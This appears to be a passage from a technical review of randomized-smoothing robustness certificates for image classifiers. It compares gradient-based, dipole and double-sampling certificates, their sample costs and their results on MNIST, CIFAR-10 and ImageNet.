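The shape of the certified region matters for attackers whose budget is not Euclidean (ℓ2). An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and an ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any pixel. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the certified region is convex. For each perturbation, the worst-case classifier returns the winning label on a convex set, and smoothing a convex set with Gaussian noise gives a function that exceeds one half on a convex set. The certified region is an intersection of such sets.

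Convexity means that a budget whose allowed set has flat faces is safe if its corners are safe, and only the corner most opposed to the gradient needs checking:

- An ℓ1 budget has its corners on the coordinate axes. The steepest descent available at a corner is the largest entry of the gradient, in absolute value.
- An ℓ∞ budget has the corners of a cube. The steepest descent is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient divided by √d, where d is the number of pixel values.
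- If the attacker can change only one colour channel, under a Euclidean budget, the steepest descent is the norm of that channel's part of the gradient.

For example, if a linear classifier has p = 0.8 on a CIFAR-10 image and its gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, the ball certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.842σ and the half-space certifies 47σ. The half-space radius is larger because changing a single pixel value moves the image almost parallel to the boundary. For an attacker confined to the red channel, the ℓ2 radius rises from 0.842σ to 1.46σ. The ℓ∞ radius does not improve for this gradient, because one corner of the cube points straight at the boundary. It improves only when the gradient is uneven, and rises from 0.015σ to 0.842σ if the gradient lies entirely on one pixel value.

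Real gradients fall between these extremes. If the gradient's entries resemble independent Gaussian draws, the slope along the steepest single pixel value is about 7% of the full slope, while the slope toward the steepest corner of the cube is about 80%. The gradient should therefore help much more against ℓ1 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks, as Mohapatra and colleagues report from their experiments.

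### Limits on ℓ∞ certificates in high dimension

Researchers most often test image defences against an ℓ∞ budget, and smoothing does worst on this budget. The usual ℓ∞ certificate divides the Euclidean radius by √d. A common test lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image against this attack at p = 0.8 would require a σ of about 2.1, more than twice the full range from black to white.

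Three results from 2020 indicate that other noise cannot do much better than Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value. If an attacker raises all d values by a small amount η, their sum moves by ηd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. A base classifier that depends only on the sum will therefore detect the shift once η is around σ/√d. At p = 0.8 with two classes, the paper's upper bound on the ℓ∞ radius is 1.58σ/√d, which is less than twice the Gaussian radius of 0.842σ/√d.

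*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), studies how strong the noise must be when any noise distribution is allowed. Smoothing can protect every possible base classifier only if the noise distributions around x and around any allowed perturbation of x overlap heavily. They prove that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must then grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values, so the noise hides the content of a large enough image.

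Yang and colleagues link robustness directly to accuracy. They assume only that, for any two inputs at least a unit distance apart, some base classifier can distinguish their noisy copies. They prove that no method that uses only p can then certify an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, even if the noise distribution varies from input to input.

Euclidean radii do not shrink in this way at a fixed σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a bound by Wu and colleagues that contains a factor of 1/√d, and concludes that the Euclidean radius shrinks as the dimension grows. But the bound's other factor is the radius of a ball containing a fraction p of the noise, which grows as σ√d for Gaussian noise. At p = 0.8, the product stays near 5σ for images of any size.

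### What all the derivatives together would prove

Yang and colleagues identified extra information about the base classifier as a way around their barrier. Mohapatra and colleagues support this approach with a theorem that every Gaussian-smoothed classifier is analytic with an infinite radius of convergence. This means that the Taylor series of p at x, built from all its derivatives there, converges to the value of p at every other point.

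Two smoothed classifiers with the same derivatives at x are therefore the same everywhere. If a certificate used all the derivatives, only one smoothed classifier would fit the measurements, so the certified region would be exactly the set where p stays above one half. Mohapatra and colleagues infer that the ℓ∞ limits cannot hold for methods that use higher-order information.

The inference is correct in principle, because those limits concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same p. But Mohapatra and colleagues also say that an exact region implies large certified radii under every norm, which does not follow. Kumar and colleagues' classifier, which depends only on the sum of the pixel values, changes its smoothed label when every value moves by 0.842σ/√d, so an exact certificate would give an ℓ∞ radius no larger than that. Extra derivatives can only reveal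 ℓ∞ robustness that a network already has.

The theorem also needs exact values for infinitely many derivatives. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 first derivatives, 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and 4.8 billion third derivatives. The series may also need many orders, because in one dimension the proof guarantees that the terms shrink only beyond order 4(R/σ)², which is 100 at a distance of 5σ. If the derivatives are measured with any error, more than one smoothed classifier fits the measurements, and the certificate must again cover the worst of them. Mohapatra and colleagues' general framework accepts derivatives of any order, but they work out the certificate only for the gradient and call it a proof of concept.

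Ettedgui and colleagues say that even first derivatives take an extremely large amount of computation. They instead keep the smoothed classifier as it is and measure how often the base classifier returns the winning label under several additional noise distributions, which are used only for certification. With uniform noise on each cell of a fine enough grid, the certificate comes as close to exact as desired. The number of noise distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension, although prior knowledge of the decision boundary's shape can reduce it drastically.

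## What the extra information costs to measure and what it gains

The gradient certificate assumes the gradient norm is known, but in practice the norm, like p, must be estimated from noisy samples. A larger gradient norm means a smaller radius, so a valid certificate must use a high-confidence upper bound on the norm. Levine and colleagues say in one sentence that a lower bound is needed, but their theorem gives an upper bound. The bound must also be fairly tight to be useful. At p = 0.8, the gradient norm cannot exceed 0.280/σ, so a bound above that value does not improve on the standard certificate.

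### Estimating a gradient norm from labels

Back-propagation, the usual way to compute a network's gradients, fails here because labels change only in jumps. It can also fail for continuous scores. Levine and colleagues consider estimating the gradient from N noise samples when the score is flat except on a fraction 1/(2N) of the noise, where one component of the gradient equals 2N. That component averages 1, but more than half the time all N samples fall where the score is flat, so the estimate is zero.

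The alternative is to average the noise vectors that leave the winning label in place, which gives the whole gradient vector. Errors in the separate components add up, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the dimension d. Mohapatra and colleagues say this takes 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. They don't state what precision these samples would give, but 10 billion seems more than enough. At p = 0.8, 10 billion samples would measure a CIFAR-10 gradient to within about 0.0005/σ, and 10 million would measure it to within 0.016/σ.

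The Euclidean radius depends only on the norm, and Levine and colleagues estimate its square directly. They draw noise vectors in independent pairs, ε and ε′, and average

(ε·ε′) f(x + ε) f(x + ε′),

where f is 1 for the winning label and 0 otherwise. Because the two draws are independent, the expected value is σ⁴‖∇p(x)‖². With n pairs, the true value exceeds the estimate by more than

t = 4σ² √( d ln(1/η) / n )

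with probability at most η.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. With 50,000 pairs (100,000 samples) and η = 0.001, t is about 2.6σ². The quantity being estimated never exceeds 0.16σ², and at p = 0.8 it is at most 0.078σ², so the bound is useless. A sharper proof could not make the estimator useful at this sample size, because its standard deviation is about 0.2σ², which is larger than the quantity can be.

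Mohapatra and colleagues use the samples better. They replace f by f − ½, which leaves the average of εf unchanged, because the noise averages to zero, but makes the individual vectors shorter. They then split the samples into two halves of m each, average the vectors within each half to get X and Y, and take a single dot product X·Y. This compares every vector in one half with every vector in the other, 2.5 billion pairs instead of 50,000. With k = 0.613σ² and failure probability α, their bound for equal halves simplifies to

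σ²‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ √(X·Y + t + c²) + c,

where t = k√(√2 d ln(2/α)) / m and c² = k ln(2/α) / m.

The number of samples now grows with √d. For the same 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, t is 0.0022σ², over a thousand times smaller than before. If the true gradient is zero, the bound on its norm is typically about 0.058/σ, well below the maximum of 0.280/σ. One line of the proof is missing a factor of two. Restoring it multiplies t by √2 and raises the bound to 0.067/σ, which is still useful.

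The table shows how many samples each method needs before its bound falls below 0.280/σ, when p = 0.8, the true gradient is zero and the bound may fail with probability 0.001. The last column includes the correction.

| Images | Dimension d | Paired dot products | One dot product of two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shrunk to 7×7 | 49 | 1.8 million | theorem does not apply |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 110 million | 6,000 |
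| ImageNet | 150,528 | 5.4 billion | 32,000 |

Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem does not cover the smallest images because, at this failure probability, it requires d to be at least 122.

Attacks bounded in other norms require other statistics. For an ℓ1 budget, the certificate needs an upper bound on the gradient's largest entry, and 100,000 samples give that entry to within 0.014/σ on CIFAR-10. The error grows only with the logarithm of d. The certificate also needs a lower bound on the full norm, because a large gradient pointing away from the attack enlarges the certified region. An ℓ∞ budget requires the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is much harder to estimate. With 100,000 samples, the uncertainty in the slope towards the steepest corner of the cube is 0.16/σ, more than half the largest possible slope at p = 0.8. Four million samples reduce it to 0.026/σ.

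### Splitting the error probability

The same samples can be used to bound both p and the gradient norm, but either bound may fail. To keep 99.9% confidence overall, Levine and colleagues allow each bound a failure probability of 0.05%. If 80% of 100,000 noisy copies get the winning label, this stricter requirement reduces the standard radius by only about 0.001σ. By comparison, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.83σ to about 1.12σ with Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator, including the correction. If the gradient bound is too loose to help, the new certificate is slightly worse than the standard one because its bound on p is looser.

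The limit is more serious for inputs with high p. At p = 0.99, the largest possible gradient norm is 0.027/σ. With 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10, the estimator typically gives a bound of at least 0.041/σ, even when the true gradient is zero, so it adds nothing for inputs with p above about 0.98. The standard radii for these inputs already exceed 2σ.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Levine and colleagues tested their gradient certificate on MNIST digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels because their estimator scales poorly with dimension. They used 1,000 test images and σ = 0.25, with the same number of samples per image for the gradient and standard certificates, between 10⁵ and 10⁸. The gradient certificate was clearly better only with 10⁷ samples or more. When they reduced the images further, to ten principal components, it was marginally better at 10⁶.

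Another experiment used a two-dimensional problem in which two classes form interleaved spirals, with 10⁸ samples per point. Most gains were marginal because the regions certified by the standard radii for the two classes already nearly touched in many places. The larger gains were mainly at points in the middle of a class with the other class on several sides, where p is near a peak and its gradient is small.

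Mohapatra and colleagues tested full-size images using Cohen and colleagues' networks, with noise levels from 0.12 to 1.00. They compared certified accuracy with and without the gradient at 99.9% confidence, using 200,000 samples per image for CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 for ImageNet. The gradient improved certified accuracy marginally for Euclidean attacks on both datasets, and much more for ℓ1 attacks and for Euclidean attacks confined to the red channel.

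Sampling error cannot fully explain the small Euclidean gain, because at p = 0.8 these sample sizes are large enough to detect a gain of more than a third if the gradient is small. So either the gradients were not small, or few images had p in the range where the gradient matters. The second is certainly part of the reason, since Levine and colleagues found many ImageNet images whose noisy copies were all labeled correctly at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, which means their p was close to 1.

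Smoothing with uniform noise does poorly against Euclidean attacks, but it still certified more against ℓ1 attacks than Mohapatra and colleagues' method did. They claim the best joint performance against several kinds of attack, not the best result against each. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, they used 4,000,000 samples per image, and the improvement was small.

On ImageNet, most of the gain came at small radii. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this partly to the width of their confidence intervals. To check, they kept the values measured with 1,250,000 samples and recomputed the ℓ1 radii as if those values had come from sample sizes between 200,000 and 6,400,000. Larger assumed sample sizes extended the gain to larger radii, but not to the largest.

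### Gaussian dipole smoothing

Levine and colleagues' second method avoids the dependence on d. Gaussian dipole smoothing evaluates the base classifier at x + ε and x − ε together, and measures how often errors occur at both points. Two errors on opposite sides of x cannot both lie in the direction of the same attack. The method estimates

C_S = E[f(x + ε) f(x − ε)], the probability that both points get the winning label, and

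C_N = p − C_S, the probability that x + ε gets it and x − ε does not.

After a perturbation of length R = rσ, the winning label's probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(C_N) − r) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C_S)/2) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C_S)/2) − r).

The proof splits the winning region into a part symmetric about x and the remainder, then finds the worst arrangement of each. The worst symmetric part is a slab centred on x, and the worst remainder is a half-space.

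At p = 0.8, the radius is largest when every error has another error opposite it. Then C_S = 0.8 and C_N = 0, and the radius is 1.27σ, the same as the gradient certificate gives for a zero gradient. The radius is smallest when no error has another opposite it, as with the half-space classifier. Then C_S = 0.6 and C_N = 0.2, and the first and third terms cancel, leaving the standard radius of 0.842σ.

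Errors scattered at random fall near the lower end. If errors at x + ε and x − ε are independent, C_S = 0.64 and the radius is only 0.90σ. The gradient can be zero in that case, and knowing this would certify 1.27σ. Dipole smoothing uses weaker information than the gradient, but that information is far easier to measure. With 100,000 evaluations, its radius in this example is about 0.88σ, compared with 0.83σ for the standard certificate.

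The evaluations form only 50,000 independent pairs, and the error probability again has to cover two bounds. The penalty is still small when every sample agrees. Half as many independent samples allow about twice as much undetected error, but the slab puts half of that error on each side of x, so the two effects cancel. Only the split in error probability reduces the radius, from 0.953 to 0.947 at σ = 0.25.

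In experiments, dipole smoothing improved the certificates for many CIFAR-10 images with only 100,000 evaluations, at every noise level of 0.25 or higher. Its gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were modest. They were clearer with a million evaluations, but those tests used only 100 images from each dataset. Images with small certified radii gained the most, while those with large radii typically lost less than 1%.

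### Sampling under a second noise distribution

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure the top-class probability under two different noise distributions. (They are not the Li and colleagues behind the earlier Rényi bound.) The first distribution defines the smoothed classifier, and the second is used only to certify it, like the extra distributions of Ettedgui and colleagues. The worst-case classifier must match both probabilities.

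In the version they analyse most closely, the second distribution is the first one restricted to the ball of radius T around x. The worst-case classifier still compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, but it uses one threshold inside the ball and another outside. If the base classifier never errs inside the ball, the worst-case classifier can no longer be a half-space whose boundary cuts through the ball.

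Li and colleagues prove that with two classes, a single extra distribution can make the certificate equal the smoothed classifier's true safe distance, if that distribution covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of the labels. Choosing such a distribution would require already knowing the region.

Their main theorem uses a weaker condition, which they call concentration: the base classifier makes no errors, except on a set of probability zero, for a fixed fraction of the shortest Gaussian noise vectors. For large enough d, double sampling then certifies a Euclidean radius of at least

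0.02σ√d.

This expression is 1.1σ for d = 3,072 and 7.8σ for ImageNet's d = 150,528, though the theorem gives no minimum value for d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ in any dimension, so the certificate is not subject to the high-dimensional limits on methods that use p alone.

The theorem does not hold for ordinary Gaussian noise. In high dimension, Gaussian noise vectors have nearly the same length, and a modest shift pushes almost all of them out of the ball. Li and colleagues instead use a generalized Gaussian with density proportional to ‖ε‖^(−2j) exp(−‖ε‖²/2s²), where j is just below d/2 and s keeps the average squared length at σ²d. On ImageNet, their choice of j makes the squared length vary by about 50% around its average, compared with 0.4% for ordinary Gaussian noise.

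Li and colleagues tested for concentration with 89 ImageNet images that a smoothing-trained network classified correctly without noise. They sampled 1,000 random perturbations at each of several lengths. For most images, the network was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it. This supports treating the region of correct classification as a ball, but 1,000 samples cannot establish an error rate of exactly zero, which the theorem requires. In their simulations, the certified radius's growth with √d quickly weakens once the certificate allows for sampling error, but the radius stays larger than the standard one.

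The main experiments used 100,000 samples per image for each certificate. Double sampling divided these equally between the two distributions. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 test images per dataset, using the best of three noise levels at each radius. "Consistency" is a method that trains a network to give similar outputs on differently noised copies of an image.

| Dataset and training | Radius 1, p alone | Radius 1, double sampling | Radius 2, p alone | Radius 2, double sampling |
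|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian-type noise | 88.4% | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| MNIST, Consistency | 92.3% | 93.5% | 35.6% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian-type noise | 18.9% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 32.3% | 35.2% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian-type noise | 33.2% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| ImageNet, Consistency | 36.8% | 39.3% | 19.1% | 22.6% |

Both certificates in each row apply to the same networks and the same generalized Gaussian noise, so the difference comes from the certificate. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate from p alone, combined with ordinary Gaussian noise and strong training, gave certified accuracy similar to or slightly higher than their method's.

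Training may be part of the reason. On an ImageNet network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius under generalized noise. Training with the generalized noise itself improved the results from p alone but made the errors less concentrated, so double sampling helped less. Li and colleagues suggest designing training methods that keep the errors concentrated.

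Li and colleagues criticise the gradient certificates for gaining little while using many samples, especially on ImageNet, where Mohapatra and colleagues used 1,250,000 per image. They also object that the certificates cover only ordinary Gaussian noise. Their evidence is indirect because Mohapatra and colleagues had not released code, so Li and colleagues compared their own curves with published ones that came from different networks and noise. They also describe gradient magnitude as the only extra information that earlier Euclidean and ℓ∞ certificates had used, which overlooks dipole smoothing.

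As of 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still used the certificate from p alone as their baseline.
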